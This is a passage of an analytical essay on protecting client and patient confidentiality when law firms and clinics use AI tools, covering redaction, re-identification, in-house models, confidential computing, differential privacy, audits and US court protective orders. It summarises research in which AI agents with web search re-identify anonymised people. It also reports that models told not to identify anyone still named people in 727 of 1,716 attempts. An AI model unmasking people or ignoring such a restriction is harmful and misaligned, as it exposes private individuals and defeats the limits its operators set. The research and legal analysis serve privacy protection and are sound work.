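Many of Claude's misses were local references, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital. When the researchers named these kinds of reference in the instructions, the misses fell from 61 to 13. Trained human annotators also missed identifiers. The models removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and an expert who checked 49 of them found that all were real identifiers. A clinic that tests its software against its own staff's redactions may therefore overestimate how good both the software and the redactions are.

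The models in this test ran on Amazon's cloud, under a HIPAA agreement that barred retention and training. A doctor without such an agreement cannot use a hosted model for redaction, because sending the note to the model discloses it. Local tools avoid this problem, but their accuracy varies greatly between hospitals. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found only 39% of the names in another hospital's nursing notes, while simple dictionary tools found 97%.

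A local Llama 3 model did much better on 250 German clinical letters, removing 99.2% of the identifying characters. But *Morpheus* (2026), which describes a redaction tool for Greek, points out that the German test counted only the patient's name, birth date, number and address. Dates of care and names of institutions, which that test left out, made up 94% of what the Greek tool missed.

Redaction also makes the model's answers worse. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) replaced details with placeholders before sending text to a cloud model. None of the original values leaked, but the model could no longer answer any question that depended on an exact value. Replacing values with broader categories, such as an age range, raised the score on those questions only to 3.3%. This is a harsh test, because a doctor can put a name back into a finished letter.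 But a model can't check a dose that depends on the patient's age if it sees only a placeholder. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) reports that faulty redaction can also change clinically relevant facts.

### Identifying people in redacted text

A person can be recognisable even when the software has found every name. Wen and Li (*AgentDoxx*, 2026) used public information on 822 people who had discussed their lives on Reddit under their own names to generate interviews about work. They removed direct identifiers and asked language models, most of them with web search, to name the speakers. They then tried stronger protections on 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the speaker.

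| Protection | Average success of 12 model set-ups | Best set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Direct identifiers removed | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Standard software also masks named places, organisations and so on | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| The same, then reworded | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| A model trained on earlier attacks picks passages to remove | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| False details replace identifying ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Standard masking did so little because ordinary phrases, such as a description of a job together with a project and the years it lasted, identified people. The fire chief in the earlier example would be identifiable in the same way. Replacing real details with false ones worked better, but some models treated the false details as transcription errors because they contradicted the rest of the interview, and still named the right person. False details are also dangerous in a client's file if somebody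 forgets to change them back.

These rates are far too high for an average client, because the researchers chose people with a public presence online. Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published in anonymised form (*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*). A similar attack produced verifiable identifications for 53 of them, about 4%. Standard redaction still left 26 to 40 of the 53 identifiable, depending on the attacking model. The team's own method, AURA, left 0 to 7 identifiable and kept 72–76% of the useful information.

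AURA finds the details that could identify a person through a web search, then rewrites only those passages and tests the result. Open-weight models small enough to run locally did the rewriting about as well as a commercial one. But in that test, another model with web search chose which details to protect, so a lawyer who copied the whole procedure would send parts of the client's story to a search engine.

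The measured risk is lower for medical notes. In *Paradox of De-identification* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues removed identifiers from 222,949 notes at a New York hospital. They trained a small language model to guess six facts from what remained, including the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, and matched the guesses against a list of patients. The best attack had a 0.34% chance of picking the right person, compared with 0.0091% for simple guessing.

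The attacker needed the complete patient list, although a newer model might guess better. The paper's estimate of more than 800,000 exposed people is unsound because it applies the 0.34% to the whole US urban population. The same six facts fit many more people in a larger population, so each person is harder to single out.

In a lawsuit, the risk that an opponent can recover masked details depends mostly on what the opponent already has. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, had a small model fill in masked details in 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. It restored about 15% of them exactly when it could consult case summaries and similar material, and 57% when it could search a collection that included the original judgments. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites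 an earlier study that found a low risk for well-anonymised Swiss judgments. The employer's lawyer in the settlement case is closer to the model that could search the originals, because he has his client's employment file and all the correspondence between the parties.

Redacting one prompt at a time can also fail over a long conversation. Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, simulated doctors who revealed details such as age group, ethnicity and main diagnosis one by one. By the end, 79.9% of the simulated patients shared their details with fewer than four others in a database of 133,262. Reaching that point typically took seven details, or four when the doctor mentioned the rarest first. An attacker would still need the conversation and a database to match it against, and a larger database would contain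 more people who fit the same details.

Before sending redacted text, a firm could estimate how many people the text might describe. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes a way to do this with a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee covers only the kind of attacker the firm tested. The risk that someone will be identified also depends on who can open the text. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* discusses the secure environments in which British health researchers work with de-identified notes.

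### Running the model in-house

A firm or clinic can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. The AI company then never receives client material, so it cannot read it, train on it or show it to another customer. An opposing lawyer can still demand documents from the firm, but the firm can raise privilege itself instead of depending on the AI company to object.

Capable models need expensive machines. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the models that ran AURA, has 27 billion weights and takes up about 54 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Palacios and colleagues tested, has 1.1 trillion weights and would need about 550 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight. A sole practitioner would probably have to use a smaller model and accept worse results. In the redaction test, the smallest language model, with 20 billion weights, cut off some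 of its output and found fewer identifiers than either purpose-built tool.

Client material can still leak within a firm that runs its model locally. An assistant that searches every file can get round an information barrier, and the software may keep prompts in logs that the firm forgets to delete. The firm also has to install security updates that a provider would otherwise handle. If the model can search the web, its queries may send client details outside the firm.

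Fine-tuning a local model on client files brings back the risk of memorisation. In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a JetBrains model on the software company's own code. A membership test then distinguished code in the training data from other code with an AUC of 0.901. The test needed the model's probabilities as well as its answers, so hiding the probabilities from ordinary users would make this attack harder.

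### Separating customers and matters

Providers can keep one customer's material from reaching another by giving each customer its own storage and cache, but they then have to process the same text again for each customer. Fahey's tests of OpenRouter showed that any company between the provider and the user also has to keep its customers' material separate.

Inside a firm, the software should check which files a lawyer may open, then search only those. A restricted memo then never enters the prompt of a colleague behind the information barrier. A simpler design searches everything and instructs the model not to reveal restricted material, which is much less reliable. When Wen and Li told their models not to identify anyone, the models still named a specific person in 727 of 1,716 attempts. In 37% of the cases where the models withheld the name, they had already retrieved it.

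Someone has to update the permissions whenever a lawyer joins, leaves or changes teams, and the software has to give each summary the restrictions of every document used to produce it.

Saved memories need similar treatment. An assistant could keep a lawyer's preferred letter style in a general memory and the facts of each case in a separate one that it opens only for that case. This would be somewhat less convenient for the lawyer, because the assistant could no longer draw on one client's dispute when working on another's, but the duty of confidentiality often requires this separation.

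### Hiding the text from the operator

Confidential computing lets a provider run a model without being able to read the prompts. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory. The prompts are readable only inside that area. Before sending anything, the customer's software can request a signed statement from the chip identifying the program running there.

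*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compares this with alternatives such as calculating directly on encrypted data, and concludes that it is the only practical protection of its kind for now. The slowdown is small. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts it at under 7% on Nvidia's chips for a model with 8 billion weights and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) reports 4–8%, but warns that there are few measurements for models above 400 billion weights or for many agents sharing the same chips.

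The chips are this fast partly because they give up resistance to physical attacks. The customer must therefore still trust the cloud company to guard the machines, even though the chips were partly meant to hide text from that company. Another customer on the same machine may also learn something from the pattern of a model's memory reads. Researchers have used related weaknesses to steal secret keys from an older Intel design.

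Some systems protect only part of the model to run faster. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack that broke one such design, recovering the secrets that protect a layer of an 8-billion-weight model in about six minutes. The attack exposed the model's weights, which matter more to the model's owner than to a client.

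Encryption does not protect client material if the program inside the protected area saves prompts to a log or sends one customer's answer to another. A law firm should therefore also ask for zero data retention and an independent check of the program.

### Removing repeated text

Developers can reduce memorisation by deleting duplicates from the training data. According to *Merlin* (2026), Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that removing exact copies cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. Later work found that each near-copy contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy.

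Near-copies are harder to find than exact copies. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) uses a common rule that splits each text into overlapping runs of five tokens and treats two texts as duplicates if they share at least 80% of the distinct runs found in either. Suppose an email contains 100 distinct runs, and a reply quotes it in full and adds 60 new ones. They share 100 of the 160 runs, or 62.5%, so the rule keeps both. A firm should therefore strip quoted emails before comparing documents.

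The same paper concludes that duplication explains most of the memorisation in collections with many repeats, but its main experiments concern the memorisation that remains after removing the repeats. No duplicate filter would catch the $400,000 figure if several documents gave it in different words. Scale is a smaller obstacle for a firm than for a provider. *FOLD* (2026) describes near-duplicate removal as hard to scale for very large collections that keep growing, and few law firms have one.

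### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D' be two sets of training data that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and any set of outcomes S,

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D') in S] + δ.

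A small ε means that any outcome is almost as likely without the record as with it. The second number, δ, allows a tiny extra difference in probability.

Suppose an attack on a model trained without a particular client memo would produce the settlement figure in that memo once in 1,000 attempts, by luck. Under differential privacy with ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so training on the memo can raise the chance to at most about 7.4 in 1,000, plus δ. This limit holds for every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, and none of the other training defences offers such a guarantee.

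But the limit applies to one record. If ten documents mention the figure and each counts as a separate record, ε can reach 20. Multiplying 1 in 1,000 by e^20 (about 485 million) gives a limit far above 100%, so the guarantee no longer excludes anything, though the real risk may be much lower. With three documents the limit is about 40%, and with four it already exceeds 100%. The protected unit must therefore be the client, with all the client's documents counted as one record.

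To train a model with differential privacy, the developer calculates how each record would change the weights, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise before updating the model. To protect a whole client, the developer applies the cap to the combined change from all of that client's documents, so the firm has to know which documents concern which client. A firm also has far fewer clients than passages, so the noise does more damage to what the model learns.

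Google's VaultGemma is the best-known model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports 1 billion weights and a privacy guarantee with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about 1 in 9 billion. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and a long medical file would span many sequences. The same document could also enter the data up to seven times. Each copy counts separately, which could raise ε to 14 for a document that fits into one sequence.

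Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy, then gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. Google detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some. But VaultGemma performs only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. It answered 11% of the questions in a trivia test, compared with 40% for a similar-sized Gemma without differential privacy.

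Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning takes less computation and would suit a firm that starts from a public model, but it still reduces quality. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a 6-billion-weight model on Wikipedia articles and checked the facts in what it wrote. Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, trained models to assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries.

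| Task | Protected unit | ε | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in articles about AI (Ramesh and colleagues) | 512 tokens | 16 | 37.7% | 33.8% |
| The same | 512 tokens | 8 | 37.7% | 31.6% |
| Diagnosis codes (Dufour and Duncan) | One note | 6 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| The same | One note | 2 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Code completion (Grigorenko and colleagues) | One code sample | About 30 | 0.753 | 0.730 |

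The scores measure different things, so only the change within each row is meaningful. In the first task, the model scored 32.9% before training on any of the articles, and training on them with ε = 8 apparently taught it nothing useful about AI. Ramesh and colleagues also found that private models tend to fill gaps with false statements instead of leaving the information out, which would be dangerous in a discharge summary.

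Even at ε = 6, the diagnosis model lost more than a third of its score, and training took 38 to 49 hours instead of 3. The privacy guarantee applied to each note, so a patient with several hospital stays had less protection than ε suggests. *DP-SelFT* (Wu, 2026) reports a selective method with a better balance between privacy and quality, but describes the usual loss of quality as substantial.

JetBrains trained a model with differential privacy and lost very little quality. However, its privacy setting, an ε of 30, guarantees practically nothing, because it allows a single training record to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 10 trillion. The method may still protect data in practice. In a test of whether an attacker can tell which samples were in the training data, the AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.606, where 0.5 is random guessing. But the private model was trained on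 80,000 code samples and the ordinary one on 8 million, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the privacy method.

Another approach is to stop the model learning identifiers. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) tested this on clinical records and on 15,496 sentences from court judgments, and reports that it balanced privacy and usefulness better than the other methods compared. The approach depends on software recognising identifying details, and the software could miss a settlement figure because it may look like any other sum of money.

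### What a clean audit proves

A firm that fine-tunes a model can plant canaries (unique, made-up strings) in the training data and then try to extract them from the model. This test can reveal, before anyone uses the model, that the other defences have failed, but it doesn't prevent leaks itself. The result is harder to interpret if the firm recovers no canaries.

Suppose the firm plants 300 invented memos and recovers none. If each had an independent 1% chance of recovery, all 300 attempts would fail only about 5% of the time, so the firm can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. At a rate just below 1%, almost 200 of 20,000 real documents would still be recoverable. The calculation holds only if the memos do not affect one another, which the experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues give reason to doubt.

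The result applies only to secrets like the canaries the firm planted. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) found that the most easily memorised kind of canary depends on the fine-tuning settings, and that the text should be more random the more weights the developer lets training adjust. A firm should plant several kinds, and spread some across ten documents to imitate a client with a long file.

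An audit's value also depends on whether its attack can detect memorisation. Dufour and Duncan's membership test performed at chance level on their private models, but its AUC was only 0.565 on the model with no privacy protection. Because the test barely worked on the unprotected model, its failure on the private models is weak evidence that they don't leak training data. The firm should first run its audit on a model that it knows has memorised the canaries.

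A firm can compare real memos in the training data with ones it held back, but an earlier draft of a training memo is not a valid unseen example. Cooper and colleagues count a near-copy of a training text as part of the training data.

Some developers train a model on real letters, use it to generate artificial ones, and then share or train on only the artificial letters. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* offers a test for this approach too. The auditor trains a second model on the artificial letters and checks whether that model gives the planted canaries a higher probability than similar text that nobody planted. The test can detect traces of a canary even if no artificial letter repeats it.

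In the table, "provider only" means that the measure stops a court from getting material from the AI company, but not from the firm, which still has its own copy.

| Measure | Provider keeps or reads it | Model memorises it | Another user or matter gets it | Court demands it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the secret itself | Closed | Closed | Closed | Provider only | Less specific answers |
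| Concealing the client's identity | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced, provider only | Lost or altered facts |
| Running the model in-house | Closed | Closed unless the firm fine-tunes | Closed for outside customers, open for colleagues | Provider only | Hardware and upkeep |
| Zero data retention | Mostly closed | Closed | Reduced | Provider only, with exceptions | Some features unavailable |
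| Separate storage and caches | Open | Open | Closed between customers if every company in the chain does it | Open | Repeated computation |
| Access checks and memory per matter | Open | Open | Closed within the firm if permissions are correct | Open | Constant maintenance |
| Confidential computing | Mostly closed if the program keeps no logs | Closed on the same condition | Reduced | Provider only, on the same condition | Special hardware, slightly slower |
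| Removing duplicates | Open | Reduced | Open | Open | Processing time |
| Differential privacy | Open | Limited by proof if ε is small and the unit is the client | Open | Open | Large loss of quality |
| Canary audit | Open | Detected, not prevented | Open | Open | Extra training and testing |
| Unlearning | Open | Unreliable | Open | Open | Possible damage to other abilities |

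## What would count as adequate safeguards?

Since 2025, American judges have had to decide which AI tools a litigant may use on documents received from the other side. They set the terms in protective orders, which bind only the people in that case. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026) notes that no binding precedent establishes which terms are enough. Even so, these orders are the most specific statements American courts have made about what a provider should promise before it receives confidential documents.

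### The terms in *Morgan v. V2X*

Archie Morgan and his former employer, V2X, both wanted AI terms in their protective order but disagreed about the wording. Morgan, who had no lawyer, would have allowed any tool in a "secure, closed-circuit environment" if its terms ruled out model training and staff review. V2X proposed a longer list of conditions that applied unless the other side gave written permission. Judge Dominguez Braswell thought Morgan's version dealt mainly with intruders and V2X's seemed to describe the company's own contracts with AI providers, so she wrote her own clause. It bars users from putting confidential documents into any AI platform unless the provider has made three promises by contract and the user keeps written proof of them.

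The provider must promise not to store or use the documents "to train or improve its model". On a natural reading, this forbids storage for training but allows a 30-day log kept to detect abuse. The provider's staff could still read a flagged chat, which Morgan's own wording would probably have prevented.

The provider must also promise not to pass the documents to anyone else unless this is necessary to provide the service, and any company that receives them must accept obligations as protective as the order. A cloud host could meet this condition. The clause has no exception for subpoenas, although providers' terms normally include one. A judge would presumably not punish a user because the provider obeyed a court, but terms that let the provider volunteer chats to the police are harder to reconcile with the clause.

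The third promise is to delete the documents on request. The clause sets no deadline, so deletion within the usual 30 days might satisfy it. Another court can order that the documents be kept despite the promise. In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI had to keep deleted chats for months.

The written proof shows only what the provider promised, and the user does not have to file it with the court. The clause also works poorly for a model that runs on the user's own computer, because the user might have no contract to show even though no AI company would receive anything.

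Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that her terms would, "at least for now", rule out most, if not all, free and cheap mainstream tools for confidential documents, and that this disadvantages people without lawyers. She left Morgan free to use AI on everything else. She also warned both sides not to mark too much as confidential, since Morgan could no longer give an ordinary chatbot any document that V2X marked.

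### Flat bans and open tools

In *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council* in July 2025, a federal court in Minnesota had taken a simpler approach by forbidding the uploading of confidential data to any generative AI platform, whatever the provider promises. Bush (2026), in *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language*, calls this the bluntest of the approaches but almost impossible to break unknowingly. That was probably truer in 2025, before so much office software could summarise documents automatically. Michael Fiorito, like Morgan, had no lawyer, and so no law firm staff to review documents for him.

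A Michigan court imposed a similar ban that October in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (Berman, 2025, *Order Prohibiting Upload of Confidential Discovery Documents to Artificial Intelligence (“AI”)*). The ban is compatible with Patti's February 2026 ruling that protected Warner's own exchanges with ChatGPT, because Warner could take risks with her own strategy but not with her opponents' documents.

The broadest restriction came five days before *Morgan*, in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. People living near a chemical plant accuse its past and present owners of poisoning the air. The protective order already limited confidential documents to "closed" AI tools, which are secure and do not use the documents to train a shared model. A party also had to tell the others which tool it planned to use and let them object. Magistrate Judge Angel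 Mitchell extended these rules to every document the parties exchange. A resident may now post a non-confidential document on a website or give it to a newspaper, but may not paste it into an open chatbot.

The *Jeffries* order allows a party to train a tool on confidential documents if it uses the tool only in that lawsuit and destroys the information afterwards. The experiments on fine-tuning suggest that destroying the information should include destroying the trained model as well as the files.

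### Is recall "practically impossible"?

Mitchell relied heavily on the companies' argument that recalling a document from an open tool is "practically impossible" because the tool uses the document for continual development. The companies offered no affidavit from a cybersecurity expert. The residents called the argument speculative, but Mitchell found that they had never answered it directly.

The technical evidence supports only part of the argument. Mainstream chatbots do not learn as they answer, so a user may be able to delete a document before a later training run includes it. If the user has switched training off and the provider honours that choice, withdrawing the document only requires deleting the stored text.

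The companies were largely right about a model that has already trained on a document, because a provider is unlikely to retrain the model for one litigant and unlearning is unreliable.

But a document that can't be deleted from a model may also be impossible to extract. Mitchell feared that open tools would become a "centralized repository" making information available to the public. A language model is a poor repository for rare documents. In *Hubble*, a membership test could barely detect whether a biography planted once was in the training data. By contrast, anyone can read a document on a public website, so the residents' comparison was better than Mitchell allowed.

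The scale of a large lawsuit increases the risk. Few people post an opponent's entire document production online, but many would upload it to a chatbot for a summary. Several firms might upload the same emails, each with long quoted chains, and models are more likely to memorise repeated text. The evidence therefore supports keeping whole productions away from services that train on them, but it does not show that switching off training in a consumer account makes recall impossible.

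Mitchell also thought companies would hand over less, or black out more, if their opponents could put everything into an open tool. That argument is stronger because it depends on what companies fear, whether or not their fears are justified.

Litigants sometimes hand over a privileged document by mistake and then demand it back, and the recipient must return, sequester or destroy it. In an article published by EDRM (2026), an organisation for professionals who handle electronic evidence, Berman warns that a recipient who had already given the document to a service that trains on inputs might be unable to comply. Because nobody meant to produce the document, it would often carry no confidential label, so *Jeffries* would cover it but *Morgan* would not.

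### Later orders

Courts have not settled on one standard. In April 2026, a Nevada court approved an order in *Stansfield v. IBM* that allows even public tools if users can set them not to train on the documents, according to JetStream Security's *Nevada Federal Court Bars Uploading Discovery Into Public AI Tools*. In May, a California judge refused to add an AI clause in *Litton v. Roblox* because the judge's standing order already dealt with AI. That order requires users to keep records of their compliance, such as their prompts.

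Criminal courts have approved some of the stricter terms. In *United States v. Hoskins*, also in May, an Illinois court required defence lawyers to name each AI tool to the prosecution and wait for an acknowledgement before using it. The lawyers must also certify that the tool does not train on the material. A New York order in *United States v. Dygdon*, which Berman quotes, requires similar certifications for any tool the defendant uses.

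| Order | AI tools allowed for protected documents |
|---|---|
| *Jackson*, Washington, June 2025 | Tools whose provider keeps no rights in the data, or agrees to be covered by the order |
| *Fiorito*, Minnesota, July 2025 | No generative AI |
| *Jeffries*, Kansas, March 2026 | Closed tools, after notice to the other side |
| *Morgan*, Colorado, March 2026 | Tools whose contracts contain the three promises |
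| *Stansfield*, Nevada, April 2026 | Public tools too, if users can prevent training |
| *Hoskins*, Illinois, May 2026 | Tools that the defence has named and certified |
| *Pujas*, New York, June 2026 | "Enterprise-grade" tools with a binding ban on training and product improvement |

The labels "open" and "closed" can mislead. An order in *RMME v. Majestic Steel*, reproduced in Cimplifi's *Stepping Up to the Plate* (2026), defines an open system as one whose code, training data or underlying models are public. Under that order, an open-weight model running on a law firm's own computer would count as open even though it sends nothing to anyone, while ChatGPT could count as closed if it had suitable safeguards. In *Jeffries*, by contrast, "open" describes what happens to users' documents, which is much closer to the actual danger. Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* sensibly recommends defining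 concrete safeguards and avoiding references to particular tools. Product names can change, and V2X's proposed clause named Google's Bard after Google had renamed it Gemini.

A ruling on 2 December 2026 shows how hard it can be to certify a provider's conduct. Airbnb is suing Alan Tillman, who has no lawyer, over trademarks. The protective order in the case required anyone who intended to submit confidential documents to an AI tool to certify in writing that the tool was secure, kept unauthorised people out and could delete everything. Robinson (2026) reports in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* that Tillman kept Airbnb's files on his own hard drive and let OpenAI's Codex agent open the folder. He argued that he had uploaded nothing.

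Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland held that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files. Tillman had an account at the Business level or higher, but he had not made the certification and said he could not certify the provider's retention or backup systems. Wieland barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential documents and made him pay the company's reasonable expenses for briefing its sanctions motion. She refused to ban him from using AI in the rest of the case.

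### What is reasonable for three kinds of material?

The usual American rule requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to protect their own client's material. Whether efforts are reasonable depends on the sensitivity of the information, the likelihood of a leak without further safeguards, and the cost and burden of those safeguards. A protective order covering the other side's material can be stricter, partly because that side did not choose the lawyer or the tool.

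Leben interprets the likelihood of a leak as how much one more safeguard would reduce the remaining risk. Otherwise, a lawyer would have to buy a better product every time a vendor released one. Leben's interpretation makes it possible to say which safeguards would be enough for particular documents. The answers below apply the American factors, and a stricter local rule or court order would override them.

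| | Routine contract | Settlement memo | Psychiatric note or informant's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the provider | Confidentiality, no training, deletion within about 30 days | The same, with subcontractors bound and prompt notice of breaches and legal demands | For the note, a HIPAA agreement with no training and zero retention; for the name, no contract is enough |
| Technical measures | Training off, no public links | $400,000 removed, access limited to the case team, no memory shared between cases | In-house model if possible for the note; a code in place of the name, with other clues removed |
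| Consent | General notice | Specific consent if the figure stays in | Written authorisation where therapy notes require it; a client cannot consent for an informant |

Suppose a lawyer wants a summary of a bakery's oven lease. The leasing company already knows the terms, and most of the wording appears in thousands of similar contracts. A competitor might like to know the price, but would be unlikely to learn it from a chatbot.

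A carefully configured consumer account could be enough for this contract if its terms promise confidentiality and limit staff access. Letting the provider train on the lawyer's inputs would be hard to defend even for this contract, because the lawyer loses nothing by opting out. The lawyer should also check whether the contract forbids sharing its terms with outsiders. A business account would make it easier to claim privilege for the lawyer's questions, but a routine lease may contain little advice worth protecting.

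The settlement memo needs more protection because the employer could profit from reading it. If learning the figure would save the employer $500,000, a safeguard that cuts the chance of a leak by 1 in 10,000 is worth about $50 to the client. Nobody has measured the real probability, but on these numbers a modest subscription can be reasonable for a lawyer with dozens of such cases. Deleting the figure takes a few seconds and removes most of the danger, so it is worth doing on almost any estimate.

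Even with the figure removed, the lawyer's strategy still needs protection. The terms in *Morgan* would cover the provider's main uses of it, but the lawyer also needs prompt notice of legal demands so that she can claim privilege before the provider hands anything over. Zero retention would be better still if she can get it easily. With the figure removed and these terms in place, general notice to the client should normally be enough. If she wants to leave the figure in, she should explain why to the client, who would bear the loss, and ask for permission.

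Using a consumer account whose provider trains on the memo would be a poor choice even with the client's consent. ABA Formal Opinion 512 could permit it if her consent were informed, but she would be risking privilege and secrecy for an answer she could get more safely elsewhere.

A leaked psychiatric note can harm the patient for decades. The clinic should run the model on its own computers if it can do so competently. If it can't, a hosted service could be adequate, provided that the clinic has the right HIPAA agreement, the provider does not train on the clinic's data, and the clinic has checked that zero retention covers every feature it uses. The clinic should remove identifying details that the task does not need, but should not rely on this alone, because the best-balanced model in the Houston test still missed about two identifiers per note.

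For separately kept psychotherapy notes, the therapist may also need the patient's written authorisation. The contract with the provider still needs to be strong if the patient agrees, because a patient in distress is badly placed to judge the provider's retention terms. A clinic should not fine-tune a shared model on these notes without a strong privacy guarantee that covers each patient's whole file, such as differential privacy, and evidence that the model is still useful.

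The informant's name is different again because the person in danger is not the defence lawyer's client, so the client can't waive the informant's protection. Defence lawyers may learn the name from documents the prosecution gives them. Bush lists informant recordings among the reasons for strict AI terms in criminal cases.

The lawyer should replace the name with a code by hand before using any AI tool, and remove the places, dates and relationships that would reveal it. If the task needs those details, the lawyer should either do the work without AI or, if the court order allows it, use a local model without web access. Even a small chance of a leak is hard to justify when the leak could get someone killed and the name adds almost nothing to the model's answer.

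### Small firms and people without lawyers

Craig Ball, a commentator on electronic evidence, argues that courts are demanding expensive products for no real gain in security. According to eDiscovery Today's *Is There a Double Standard with AI Protective Orders?* (2026), he compares legal platforms costing $150,000 a year with $20 consumer subscriptions that use the same models and cloud infrastructure. He says that when training is switched off, the consumer terms contain substantially the same promises as the business contracts.

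Ball is right that a high price does not make a service safe, but services can differ in important ways in what they promise. Two customers' documents may be kept for different periods even if they are on the same computers. The order to preserve deleted chats, for example, covered ChatGPT Plus but exempted Enterprise customers. Consumer users also have to find the setting that controls whether their chats are used for training, and Anthropic changed its default in 2025.

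Courts can reduce the unfairness by asking for specific promises and accepting any product whose provider makes them. *Morgan* does this, though few cheap products qualified when Dominguez Braswell wrote it. The term "enterprise-grade" in *Pujas* is less useful because it could lead to arguments about the product's market, when the judge needs to know what happens to the documents. In *Orechovesky v. BNY*, another New York order from the same day, the court listed three acceptable products. Ball objects that the court did not say whether they were examples of the standard or exceptions to it.

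Berman gives Ball's own list of requirements: no training, no public access, separation between cases, deletion at the end and documentation. The list is close to *Morgan* but usefully adds separation between cases. It could allow a cheap service that meets its terms, but a litigant would still have to understand the settings and keep the evidence.

In *Jeffries*, the residents said that losing open tools would raise their costs, but they gave no estimate, and Mitchell found no undue burden. A litigant in the same position should get a price for a compliant tool and show the judge how much it would save. The judge could then make the party that wants stricter terms pay for the tool. A neutral company should run it, because an opponent who ran it could learn the user's strategy from the prompts.

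Restrictions can also become a bargaining tool. In August 2026, defence counsel in *United States v. Thomas* accused prosecutors of "holding hostage" the evidence until the defence accepted their AI terms. According to Berman, the judge refused both the lawyer's request for immediate production and the government's request to enter its proposed order, and told the two sides to keep negotiating. Judges could at least require immediate production of material that needs no special protection, though in *Thomas* the government's draft order treated everything as protected.

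### Backups and the comparison with email

Ball's complaint about deletion is harder to answer. Lawyers have long promised to destroy an opponent's documents when a case ends, and he points out that courts said little about backup tapes or archived email. Nobody expected a lawyer to inspect an email company's backup system. Tillman could not certify OpenAI's backups, but most users of most online services would have the same problem.

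A sensible clause would require the provider to delete working copies promptly, let backups expire on a stated schedule and not use the backups for any other purpose before then. Any user, including a sole practitioner, could then honestly certify that the contract contains this clause and that they have deleted everything under their own control.

The comparison with email may justify tolerating backups, but not training on client material. The provider can erase an ordinary backup on schedule, but may be unable to remove one document from a trained model. Training also serves the provider's business more than the client's case. A ban on training is therefore reasonable even where a demand for instant deletion of every backup is not.

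### Checking what the provider does

All these terms depend on promises that customers mostly cannot check. Outsiders can test some of these promises, as Gu and colleagues did with shared caches, but promises about training are much harder to test.

A firm could put an invented memo into a business account and test the provider's next model for traces of it. If the provider had broken its promise not to train on client material, but had trained on only a single copy of the memo, the model would probably show little trace of it, so the firm could conclude very little from finding nothing. An independent auditor with access to the training data could search it for the memo's invented names.

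The same auditor could look for the memo in logs and backups after the deletion date, see which employees had opened it and check whether subcontractors still held copies. Using invented memos would spare the auditor from reading real clients' files. The auditor should open ordinary accounts under names the provider does not recognise, so that the provider cannot treat them specially. A certificate confirming only that a deletion policy exists would be far less useful than these checks.

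Audits cost money, but one published audit could serve all of a provider's customers. A sole practitioner would then have much the same evidence as a large firm with its own security staff. The auditor would need to repeat the tests after important changes to the product or its terms, since an audit of last year's system may provide little evidence about a new memory feature.

Even a good audit could miss a leak, and a client might never notice one, so if providers had to report only proven disclosures, they might report almost nothing about memorised text. They should also have to report when they discover that they have trained on excluded chats, kept text past its deletion date or let unauthorised people open it. HIPAA agreements already require suppliers to report uses the contract does not allow, so this would extend an existing requirement to other client material.

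Penalties should not depend entirely on proof of harm either. In a case unrelated to AI, a federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay Uber $30,000 for misusing confidential documents. Bloomberg Government's *Attorney in Uber Assault Cases Fined $30,000 for Data Misuse* (2026) reports that Uber had asked for $168,573 but not shown significant actual or likely harm. A client whose secret entered a model might find harm even harder to prove. Contracts could set a reasonable payment in advance for forbidden training, but only customers with bargaining power are likely to get such a term unless regulators require it.

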